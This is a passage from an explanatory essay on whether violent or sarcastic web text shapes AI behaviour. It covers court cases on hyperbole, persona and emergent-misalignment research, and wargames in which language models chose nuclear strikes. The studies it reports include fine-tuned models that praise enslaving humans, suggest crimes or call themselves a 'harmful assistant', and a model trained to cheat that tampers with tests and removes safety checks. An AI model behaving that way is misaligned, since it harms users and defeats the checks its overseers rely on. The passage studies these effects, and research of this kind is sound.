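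The count of 48 incidents is also old, and *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* says that political violence in the United States has increased in recent years. But even 2.9% of American adults is more than seven million people, so the increase would have to be enormous to close the gap.

### How courts tell hyperbole from threats

Judges have to decide what particular violent words meant, and they explain their reasons. Their cases therefore show which cues distinguish exaggeration from literal statements, and how many of those cues a model would find in the text.

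The U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) distinguishes true threats from jests and hyperbole, which in context "do not convey a real possibility that violence will follow". Its example of hyperbole is "I am going to kill you for showing up late". Whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, regardless of what the speaker meant. But to punish the speaker, the state must also prove that he was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence.

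Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer who had never met him and never answered. She blocked him repeatedly, and each time he opened a new account. Some of the messages were dull, such as one saying he was going to the store and asking if she would like anything. Others suggested that he was watching her, and one read, "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. The court set aside his conviction because the state had not been required to show that he was aware of how threatening his messages were.

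Ranking texts by their violent words would put the court's joke about lateness above nearly everything Counterman wrote. His messages were frightening because they came from a stranger who would not stop. A model could detect this from the whole series, including the blocked accounts, but not from a single message.

The U.S. Supreme Court also relied on context in the case of Robert Watts, the protester who had spoken of putting President Johnson in his sights. According to the full opinion in *Watts v. United States* (1969), he had just said he would refuse to join the army, so his threat depended on a condition he had vowed would never come about. His lawyer said he had also laughed along with the crowd. A jury convicted him for the remark, and an appeals court upheld the conviction two to one before the Supreme Court reversed it.

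Justice William Douglas, who agreed with the reversal, listed earlier cases that had ended worse for the defendants. In the 15th century, the keeper of an inn called the Crown reportedly told his son he would make him "heir to the Crown", and was hanged, drawn and quartered for it. American courts had upheld convictions, under the law prosecutors used against Watts, of a man who wished President Wilson in hell and of people whose posters urged passers-by to hang President Roosevelt.

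In the best-known English case, snow closed Robin Hood airport in January 2010 and threatened Paul Chambers's plan to fly to Belfast to meet someone he knew from Twitter. According to Inforrm's *Case law Chambers v DPP Twitter joke case appeal successful* (2012), he tweeted that the airport had a week and a bit to sort itself out, "otherwise I'm blowing the airport sky high!" A court convicted him under a law against menacing electronic messages, but the High Court overturned the conviction in July 2012.

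In *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), the High Court held that a message lacks menace if it creates no fear in the people who receive it or might reasonably be expected to see it, according to a 2012 case summary from LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors. The judgment added that people remained free to engage in "banter or humour, even if distasteful to some". In an earlier English case, *DPP v Collins*, which vLex reproduces, a judge said that the same content may be menacing in one message and harmless in another. He gave the example of a scriptwriter's email to a film director, which threatens nobody even if the dialogue it discusses is full of threats.

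Chambers's tweet has a target, a deadline and a method, as a real bomb threat might. It reads as a joke mostly because it is part of a public complaint about the weather. A model could learn from many similar posts that real bomb threats seldom begin with a complaint that the airport is closed. It would have more trouble recognizing the exaggeration in Watts if the transcript left out the laughter.

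Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her separate opinion in *Counterman*, reproduced by FindLaw, that a jury's view of when angry hyperbole goes too far will depend on language norms that differ greatly between communities. Outsiders may misread members of religious and cultural minorities, and a teenager may repeat a phrase from an online forum without thinking about how it sounds. A language model has read text from more communities than any juror has, but it may not know which community a particular message came from.

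### How well models recognise what people mean

Most of the available error rates are for a slightly different task, recognising violent or hateful content whether or not the writer means it. Matter and colleagues had two people label 3,028 posts from the incel forum as explicitly violent, implicitly violent or non-violent, and compared GPT-4's labels with theirs. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two people scored 0.65 with each other. GPT-4 scored 0.62 with one and 0.54 with the other, so it did almost as well as a second person. The same article cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 correctly classified up to 80% of examples of implicit hate, an error rate of at least one in five.

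Both models are now old, and current ones probably do better, but more recent models still have weaknesses. Mendu and colleagues' model missed 39% of hateful or violent pages, and the models in *FigSIM* had trouble with figurative language.

These figures don't measure how often models mistake violent jokes for threats. A model that labels "I'm burning this place down" as explicitly violent may be following its instructions correctly and still recognise that the writer is joking. When a model fails to flag a hateful joke, it is also unclear whether it missed the hatred or treated it as acceptable because of the humour.

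A more direct test would keep the sentence the same and change its surroundings. One version could place the office worker's threat among tired colleagues, another under the cartoon of the smouldering stapler, and a third after a dismissal, with the building's address. Researchers would ask the model what is likely to happen next, or measure the probability it gives to different replies. If the register view is right, the model's predictions should differ sharply across the three versions. Scoring them would be hard, because often only the writer knows whether he was serious, and the people who label such posts disagree with one another.

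### Threats that were real and a record that favours them

People sometimes reveal an intention to do harm before acting, which researchers call leakage. Brown and colleagues give the example of the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, after sharing his plans online in the preceding days and hours. Another man announced his intentions on the social network Gab moments before an attack on an American synagogue that killed 11 people. A corpus that includes such posts contains violent talk that the writers meant, often posted in the same places and written in the same slang as the jokes.

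This poses a difficulty for the register view but does not refute it. On this view, some threats are sincere, and models will learn to recognise them where the text gives enough cues. But writing a threat as a joke removes some of those cues. Extremists have good reasons to do this, because jokes attract less attention from moderators and are easier to disown.

A second difficulty is that later writing can overrepresent the posters who went on to attack. In the invented example of a million posters and ten attackers, suppose that reporters write 500 articles about each attacker, all quoting his old posts, and that one in 10,000 of the harmless posters appears in an article that mentions that nothing happened. That makes 5,000 texts in which an attack follows a violent post and about 100 in which none does. Among the texts that give both the threat and the outcome, 98% end in an attack, although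 only 0.001% of the threats were followed by one.

Even the harmless cases on record are unusual. People wrote at length about Watts and Chambers because the authorities took their jokes for threats. Far fewer texts record airport jokes that caused no trouble.

Supporters of the register view can answer that a model also reads the original threads. People seldom state in those million posts that no attack followed, but the threads do show that the conversation continued. A model can learn that violent posts lead to banter in a forum thread and to violence in a news story, because the two kinds of document look different. Which lesson it applies will then depend on what its prompt resembles. A chat log should lead it to expect banter, while an incident report that quotes someone's old messages could lead it to expect violence, even if the person was joking.

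### Why understanding a joke may not prevent a violent choice

The weakest step in the argument is from understanding exaggeration to choosing peaceful actions. A person can recognise a joke about arson and still commit arson for the insurance money. Similarly, knowing how people exaggerate helps a model interpret their words, but the model needs some other reason to prefer a peaceful action over a violent one.

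Recognizing exaggeration matters most when an agent acts on what someone else has written. If an office manager tells an agent to "kill everyone's calendar for Friday and nuke the 8 a.m.", the agent should cancel some meetings. An agent that understands hyperbole will do less damage than one that doesn't. In a simulated crisis, by contrast, the agent may read formal briefings and choose its own moves, so there may be no exaggeration to interpret.

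The register view could also support a more worrying prediction. On the web, violent exaggeration belongs to a kind of play in which nobody gets hurt, and a war game is also play. A model that recognises the game as a game might choose a nuclear strike in the same spirit in which a bored teenager types "nuke them all", because neither act has real consequences. The base model in Rivera and colleagues' simulations that explained a strike with "We have it! Let's use it" may have been doing something like this. If so, understanding the register correctly did not stop it from choosing the strike.

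In a simulation, that kind of joke does no harm. But an agent connected to real equipment might see a very similar description and list of actions. If it mistook the situation for another game, the equipment would receive its choice as an ordinary command.

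## The view that such text forms characters which later training can call up

A model that learns to recognise exaggeration also learns about the people who exaggerate. From many posts like the office worker's, it could learn a type of writer who is sarcastic, fed up and quick to threaten arson. It also learns villains from fiction and trolls from forums. According to the third view, pretraining supplies all these characters, and an ordinary assistant does not behave like any of them. But later training can push the assistant towards one of them, and it may then take on habits of that character that the examples in that training never showed.

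On this view, a model trained on violent exaggeration could end up playing the joker, or someone worse who talks in much the same way. The exaggeration doesn't make the model violent by default, though the inheritance view suggests it might.

### Learning many characters and playing one

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, give the fullest statement of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that to predict a story or a forum thread well, a model has to keep track of what the people in it want and how they behave. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. The model has David write a lukewarm one. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant,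 which is the character users normally meet.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. A person can be formal at work and casual with friends and still have one persona. By this definition, the office worker's persona includes his threat of arson, his polite emails to clients and the fact that he has never burned anything down.

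Some of an assistant's behaviour is hard to explain unless the model draws on characters from its pretraining text. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI obsessed with paperclips is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, and Anthropic's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded such a goal.

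To predict what a training example will do, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. Bayes' rule expresses the idea:

P(character | prompt, answer) ∝ P(character | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a weight of 98% to a careful assistant, 1.5% to a sarcastic joker and 0.5% to a villain. The careful assistant gives dangerous advice one time in 1,000, and the other two give it one time in five. After a single example of dangerous advice, the weights become about 20% for the careful assistant, 60% for the joker and 20% for the villain. Real training is much more gradual, but the weights move in the same direction. The joker ends up ahead of the villain only because it started ahead. More joking in the training text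 might therefore help if it made a joker a more likely explanation for bad advice than a villain, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The rule also explains inoculation prompting. A model trained on insecure code can become malicious in general, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare the technique to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. By the same reasoning, an assistant that writes a murderous rant about ticket machines is only being helpful if a user asked for one, but the same rant in reply to a question about train times would suggest a different character.

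### Bad advice that spreads

Most of the evidence for this view comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples leads to broad harmful behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a finished model by training it further on a small dataset of insecure code. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans.

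In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The car advice contained no such suggestions, but someone who deliberately gives drivers dangerous advice is more likely than an honest mechanic to make them.

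Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, without giving the model any examples to copy. A single-number reward carries little information, so the model had probably already learned the broader pattern. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some models trained this way.

### How researchers look for a character inside a model

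As a model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The list is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a large dictionary of simpler parts:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a direction in the space of possible activations, and each a measures how strongly its direction is present. For any one token, nearly all the a's are zero. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder had 2.1 million directions, or features, and used 64 of them at a time. Researchers don't specify the features' meanings in advance. They collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what those texts have in common, so a label such as "sarcasm" is an interpretation.

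The next step is to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Researchers give both versions the same prompts, average each feature's activation and subtract:

Δ = average activation after − average activation before

A large positive Δ means that fine-tuning made the feature more active, but the change could be a side effect. To find out whether the feature influences behaviour, researchers steer the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations as it writes:

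h' = h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes the model towards whatever the feature represents, and a negative α pushes it away. If a positive push makes a normal model misbehave, and a negative push makes a misaligned model behave, the feature probably helps cause the misbehaviour. A push that is too strong produces nonsense, so both Wang and colleagues and the later study by Vetter and colleagues set α low enough to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

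### The toxic and sarcastic features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues tested the 1,000 features that bad-advice training had increased most, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. They named the strongest one the toxic persona. Increasing this feature in GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and reducing it in misaligned models made them behave better.

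The texts that activate this feature most are usually quotations from morally questionable people. In one, two German airmen of the Second World War laugh about the nice targets they found, such as mansions on a mountainside. Their talk is violent and joking but not exaggerated, because they had really fired at the houses.

Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or something close to it. Wang and colleagues labelled three of them sarcastic advice, sarcasm and satire, and sarcasm in fiction. The other three cover mock instructions on "what not to do", understatement and scathing reviews. The texts that most strongly activate the sarcastic-advice feature include a parody of a yoga class that tells the reader to crash to the mat and land on the neck.

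The yoga parody suggests why sarcasm and malice might be close together in a model. The parody is funny because nobody would seriously recommend landing on one's neck, but the same instruction is dangerous when an assistant gives it to someone who has asked for help with a stretch. Dangerous advice in a model's training data is therefore consistent with at least two kinds of adviser, a malicious one and a sarcastic one.

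Which of these the model draws on seems to depend on how blatant the advice was. Wang and colleagues compared obviously bad advice, such as never seeing a doctor, with subtle errors full of technical detail. The obviously bad advice activated two of the sarcasm features more than the subtle errors did, and led to more satirical or absurd answers. The automated grader counted such answers as incoherent and left them out of the misalignment score, so the score mostly measures apparently serious malice rather than jokes.

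Training on bad advice also weakens the default character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that the feature this training reduced most is normally active at the start of every ChatGPT answer. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model. A joker or villain may therefore emerge partly because training has weakened the helpful assistant.

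### When the characters form

If pretraining creates these characters, they should already exist in base models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for them in 17 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They had each version write as a character with a certain trait, such as evil, and as a character without it. They used the difference between the average activations in the two cases as a steering direction.

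Usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. Directions taken from the model at this early point could still steer the finished assistant, so post-training had not removed them. Post-training mostly made evil and flattering behaviour less likely, chiefly in a stage that trains the model to prefer good answers over harmful ones.

The evil direction reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the difference to evil being common and shallow online, while humour takes more skill with language. This is a difficulty for the register view, at least for small models, because a model may be able to imitate a menacing speaker long before it can imitate a funny one. However, the experiment measured only writing, and writing a good joke is harder than recognising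 one.

### One million web pages

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked which web pages such characters come from. They worked with four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

They first fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also trained a twin of each misaligned model on good advice in the same field, to control for changes due to the subject alone. An automated judge then scored 240 answers from each model to eight open-ended questions. Between 16.7% and 35.0% of the misaligned models' answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% of their twins'.

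The features that rose in the misaligned models included sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model drop its rules. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. Vetter and colleagues picked 126 promising features, and steering with 25 of them made an aligned model misbehave. Steering with features drawn at random from the same pool almost never did. The table gives the strongest feature and several that are closer to violent exaggeration.

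| Model | Feature | Misaligned answers under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Lethal force advocacy | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Sarcastic asides | 11.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sarcastic praise | 10.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Irreverent parody | 9.2% |

The 62.1% is well above the 35.0% that fine-tuning produced. Under this steering, Gemma 3 called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical.

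Training on bad legal, medical or security advice strengthened features for mockery much more than features for talk of killing. In Gemma 3, the feature for sarcastic asides was among the 32 that rose most in all three fields. The lethal-force feature, which responds to threats, retaliation and arguments for killing, ranked 200th after legal training and 4,063rd after medical training, and it fell after security training. In Gemma 2, the feature for sarcastic praise was always among the top five. Steering a model's representation of violent talk can change its behavior, but training on ordinary bad advice hardly affected that representation.

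Vetter and colleagues then took a million pages from Common Crawl, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. For several features, the highest-ranked pages were about villains, domination and abuse, including character descriptions from fan sites and first-person accounts by victims. Blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects were also common.

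The pages that activated the sarcasm features covered many topics and genres but shared irony, mockery and cynical criticism. For some features, no single topic accounted for more than 10% of the top pages. This supports the first step of the register view, that models represent a manner of speaking separately from the topic. It also means that a filter that removes pages by topic would miss most of this material.

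The ranking identifies pages that activate a feature in a finished model, which doesn't show that those pages created the feature. Gradient-based attribution, by contrast, is meant to estimate which training examples made an output more likely. The companies haven't published the four models' training data, so Vetter and colleagues used an open corpus instead. The real corpora probably contain similar pages, but a model could have learned sarcasm from novels or film scripts and then recognised it in blogs.

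### Human pages and synthetic answers

If the pages had formed the features, training on them again might bring out the same characters. Vetter and colleagues tested this with pages for three features: the jailbreak persona in Gemma 3, rhetoric that urges collective action in Gemma 2, and the language of abusive control in Llama. They selected pages that could pass as answers and had a model write a question for each.

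In the reformatted version, GPT-4o-mini removed menus, adverts and other clutter but kept the page's content and tone. In the synthetic version, it used the page only as a starting point for a new question and answer. For comparison, Vetter and colleagues did the same with random pages, without the selection step. The table shows the results for the two Gemma models with 1,000 training examples and the same learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. The first figure is the share of misaligned answers, and the second is the share of incoherent ones.

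| Training text | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected pages, reformatted | 2.3% / 73.3% | 4.6% / 32.1% |
| Random pages | 3.8% / 66.3% | 1.7% / 37.1% |
| Synthetic answers from selected pages | 6.3% / 16.3% | 10.4% / 9.6% |
| Synthetic answers from random pages | 3.8% / 9.2% | 4.0% / 8.8% |

Training on human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. The highest rate of misalignment from reformatted pages was 4.58%, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Training on synthetic answers from the same pages raised misalignment to 10.42% in Gemma 3, with far less incoherence. The effect carried over to Gemma 2, which reached 10.83% after training on answers that came from Gemma 3's pages.

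The content of the pages still mattered. Across the two models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high after training on synthetic answers from selected pages as after training on those from random pages. Vetter and colleagues warn that this comparison uses repeated answers to the same eight questions and only one training run per condition, so its statistical significance is less certain than it looks.

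Wang and colleagues had also got weak results from human writing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code from real projects, wrong answers to mathematics problems, and faulty questions and answers on other subjects. Some of the models seemed misaligned, but these were also the incoherent ones. Once they excluded models that were too incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. Models trained on four of the datasets after GPT-4o had lightly rewritten them were less incoherent and also less misaligned. Machine phrasing is therefore not enough to make a model malicious. It may mainly keep the model coherent, so that harmful content can have an effect.

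Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant. A synthetic answer does this efficiently because it shows an assistant replying cruelly to a user's question. A villain's speech copied from a fan site shows a villain talking, and it reads oddly as an answer even with the site's menus removed. But the researchers did not test human-written answers in the same format as the synthetic ones, so they can't tell whether the format or the machine's phrasing made the difference.

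The human pages' lack of effect is only mildly reassuring about violent exaggeration. None of the three features in this test was a sarcasm feature, and the selection favoured pages that normalise harm, which would exclude most violent jokes about things like ticket machines. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on a thousand pages also differs greatly from pretraining on billions, so raw web text can have no effect in fine-tuning and still have formed the character during pretraining.

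Continued pretraining on human posts has had a clearer effect. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), models trained further on junk posts from Twitter/X reasoned worse and developed what the study calls dark personality traits. The posts counted as junk because they were trivial, so they weren't necessarily violent. The result suggests that ordinary human posts can change a model's character when it trains on them as documents instead of answers, but the study did not test whether an agent would act differently.

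### Which characters rub off

An assistant is probably not equally likely to take on every character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short machine-written stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes rude, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice while still sounding friendly. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. The characters were all human, and the model had seen them only in stories.

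A second experiment gave different quirks to different characters. When told not to do something, helpful characters began to talk about bees and dismissive characters about crows. The trained assistant mostly talked about bees. It became more likely to show the dismissive characters' quirks when its system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) told it to be dismissive and unhelpful.

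An assistant that wrote stories on request took on traits of the people in them, even though doing so showed only that it could write stories. *Story Imprinting* acknowledges that this may be a problem for Marks and colleagues' model.

If the pattern also holds for pretraining, the commuter who says he wants to drown the designer of the ticket machine should have little influence on an ordinary assistant, because he isn't helping anyone. The recipe blogger who says she wants to murder her blender should have more, because she explains things patiently and answers questions. She sets a good example, because after her violent joke she tells the reader how to make soup. The commuter's influence should grow when a company gives its agent an abrasive personality, or when a player asks it to trash-talk opponents in a game.

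An experiment with swearing comes closer to isolating the effect of a manner of speaking. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a forum post, describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 factual answers about Wikipedia topics, to which another model had added swear words without changing the facts. The fine-tuned model took on a coarse and sometimes selfish character, but a mostly harmless one. Asked what it wished for, it once demanded help tracking down a woman who had left it, although the training answers contained nothing similar. More often, it just swore at the user while trying to help.

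The automated judge rated many of these answers as badly misaligned, even after the author told it to ignore profanity. When the author read the 75 worst-rated answers, only a minority seemed malicious. A judge that mistakes swearing for misalignment would probably also have trouble with violent jokes, so people would need to check the scores in any experiment on such jokes.

### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

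A new character may not explain all of the misbehaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Misaligned models gave less stable answers when researchers asked them the same question several times in the same role. Some of their nastier answers could therefore come from a failure to keep to a role.

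*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* gives a more mathematical reason. Models can learn to give bad advice in only one field, but being bad in general is a more stable and efficient solution. Different kinds of bad training also lead to the same direction in a model's activations. That direction could represent a villain, or something more abstract, such as the opposite of what the user wants, which would fit both malice and sarcasm.

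What a model has already learned seems to affect how fine-tuning changes it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used activations from before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards. Their predictions accounted for between 22% and 52% of the variation. This fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model, but it doesn't show that this is a character or that it came from any particular kind of text.

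### From bad answers to bad actions

Nearly all of these experiments measured what models wrote. A model that writes fantasies about ruling the world in a chat may still book a meeting correctly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), emergent misalignment carried over well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of task. For example, a model that learned to give bad medical advice would probably give bad legal advice too, but might behave better on tasks other than giving advice.

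Models can also behave worse as agents than in conversation. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on a misaligned model's descriptions of itself. Misbehaviour in agent tasks rose, while misaligned statements stayed comparatively rare. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but left it misaligned in agent tasks. A chat test could therefore miss a character that appears only in agent tasks.

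Wang and colleagues came closest to linking a feature with an action. They trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests that checked its code. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but in other scenarios it was more likely to remove safety checks that blocked its goal. Its toxic persona feature also became more active. When the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with individual features, the toxic persona feature increased this kind of sabotage, and a feature for descriptions of crimes increased it more than any other they tried. Representations that a model probably learned from text can therefore affect its choices, at least under artificial steering and when the choices involve no violence.

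Nobody has run a similar test with the sarcasm features and an agent that has tools. A sarcastic assistant might answer a complaint about the 8 a.m. meeting with "Easy, delete everyone's calendar." In a chat, the user can laugh and ignore it, but an assistant with access to the calendar could act on it. People who make such jokes online almost never carry them out, so an assistant that imitated them faithfully would leave the calendar alone, while one that had learned only how they talk might delete it.

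## The view that the task, not the text, produces violent choices

On the task view, agents make most of their violent choices because violence happens to serve the goal. Similarly, an assistant may delete everyone's calendar because a manager told it to free up Friday no matter what and this was the quickest way, not because it is imitating a joker.

The clearest illustration is a game whose rules reward violence. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise Alpha, a fictional country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which has none. The instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, that a launch would win at once and that Beta could not retaliate. They didn't mention civilians. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of the game, and one of its answers correctly noted that the rules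 set no penalty for a launch. The rules are enough to explain these launches without a theory about violent web text.

### Three wargames with one change of goal

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory came to the task view through their own wargame. Their AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries whose old and bitter border dispute had become a military crisis. In the first game, the players set their own agendas. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

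This surprised League and Dawson, because Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of games in a tournament of simulated crises. To raise the stakes in the second game, they gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found a way out, this time without even a demonstration. In the third game, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

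League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on a game's objectives rather than on a model's disposition, but they acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They played each version only a few times. Their design also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players had no set goals at first and could describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson write that they "do not know which change mattered."

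The contrast between their second and third games is more informative than the contrast with Payne's, because the change they describe is Red's new goal. However, they don't say whether Red kept its extra weapons, and a few runs could differ by chance. The goal also explains only part of what happened. It ruled out the kind of ending the players had found before, because a country that must settle a dispute on its own terms can't accept a truce that leaves the border where it was. But it still allowed bribery, arbitration or a long blockade, so something else made nuclear weapons seem like the way to achieve it.

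An older result counts against the emphasis on goals. In an appendix to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues describe a version of their simulation in which the countries had no specific goals. In other versions, they told the models to do whatever they wanted, or told them that everything was a simulation with no effect on human lives. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any model's average escalation. The tests may have missed moderate effects, but the goals clearly didn't cause most of the escalation in that game.

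The two results would be consistent if the list of available actions mattered more than the goal. Rivera and colleagues' models still had their list of 27 actions, which included a full nuclear attack. They read that list every turn, so unlike League and Dawson's players, they didn't have to think of a nuclear attack unprompted.

One test suggests that menus distort choices only moderately. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models written scenarios about nuclear policy, each with a fixed set of answers. They then repeated a small sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice and asked any model that picked it to propose something else. In the scenarios about escalation, models rejected the menu in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the scenarios, including those on other subjects such as arms control, models made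 40 proposals of their own. For 28 of these, at least one of two reviewers judged the proposal to be closest to what the same model usually picked from the menu. Of the other 12 proposals, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. The test used single questions, however, and a menu may have more influence in a crisis that lasts for many turns.

### Attack or do nothing

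The best evidence for the task view comes from a much simpler game. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave each player two possible moves, "attack" and "do nothing". Both players move at the same time, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes for the players without giving them numbers:

attack alone > both do nothing > both attack > be attacked while doing nothing

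This is a security dilemma. Both players prefer peace to a mutual attack, but in any single round each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Staying peaceful therefore makes sense only if it leads to more peace in later rounds.

In the basic version, the players didn't know how many rounds there would be. Chupilkin then changed one thing at a time, by adding a third player, telling the players there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting them send public messages. Four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the share of games in which at least one player attacked. The figures for single models follow from the totals and differences that Chupilkin reports.

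| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| With messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |
| Three players | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% |
| Known end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Knowing when the game would end had the largest effect, although every version stopped after ten rounds. The reasoning behind this is called backward induction. In round ten there are no later rounds to protect, so both players should attack. Restraint in round nine then gains nothing, so they should attack in that round too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Many players followed this reasoning back to the first round, where 60 of the 80 games ended. Sonnet, Anthropic's model, kept the peace in all 20 basic games but in none of the 20 with a known end, although its training text was the same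 in both.

The effect of a third player is less impressive than it looks, because an extra player is also one more who might attack. If each player attacks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of war is

1 − (1 − p)² with two players, and 1 − (1 − p)³ with three.

GPT-5 Mini's 75% in the basic game implies a p of 0.5. Three such players would fight in 87.5% of games even if none of them had become more aggressive. The observed figure was 95%, which is only one or two more games in 20. Adding a third player can't by itself explain Sonnet's rise from 0% to 30%.

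Messages reduced the number of wars and made mutual attacks a smaller share of them. Both players attacked in 27 of the 52 wars in the basic game, but in only 7 of the 34 wars with messages. In the rest of those 34, one player attacked another that had chosen peace. By Chupilkin's description, players could read each other's messages only from the second round on, yet the number of games that ended in the first round fell from 51 to 33. The prospect of exchanging messages was apparently enough to keep some players from attacking.

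These games contain almost nothing that resembles a violent rant. They have no named enemies, grievances or victims, and "attack" is little more than a label for the selfish move. Models can therefore choose an "attack" by working through incentives. It is unclear whether they would reason the same way about an attack with casualties.

### Legal language and harsh language over Greenland

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) changed how they described a crisis in a more realistic game, based on the dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. Eight models took turns playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Each game lasted five rounds, and in each round every player chose one of eight actions, such as making an offer, appealing to an institution or giving way.

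With a neutral description, 10.7% of the models' actions in the English-language games were escalatory. The rate rose to 28.6% when the description presented an American acquisition as a real possibility, but was 10.9% when it stressed international law and the Greenlanders' right to decide their own future. All eight models escalated more often under the acquisition framing, though Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed.

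Adl and Williams's conclusion that legal framing strongly reduces escalation holds only in comparison with the coercive framing. The legal description did no better than the neutral one, so it may simply have left out what led the models to escalate. To test whether an appeal to law reduces escalation when coercion is also expected, one would need to put both in the same description. Their fourth, mixed framing could serve this purpose, but their main comparison doesn't use it.

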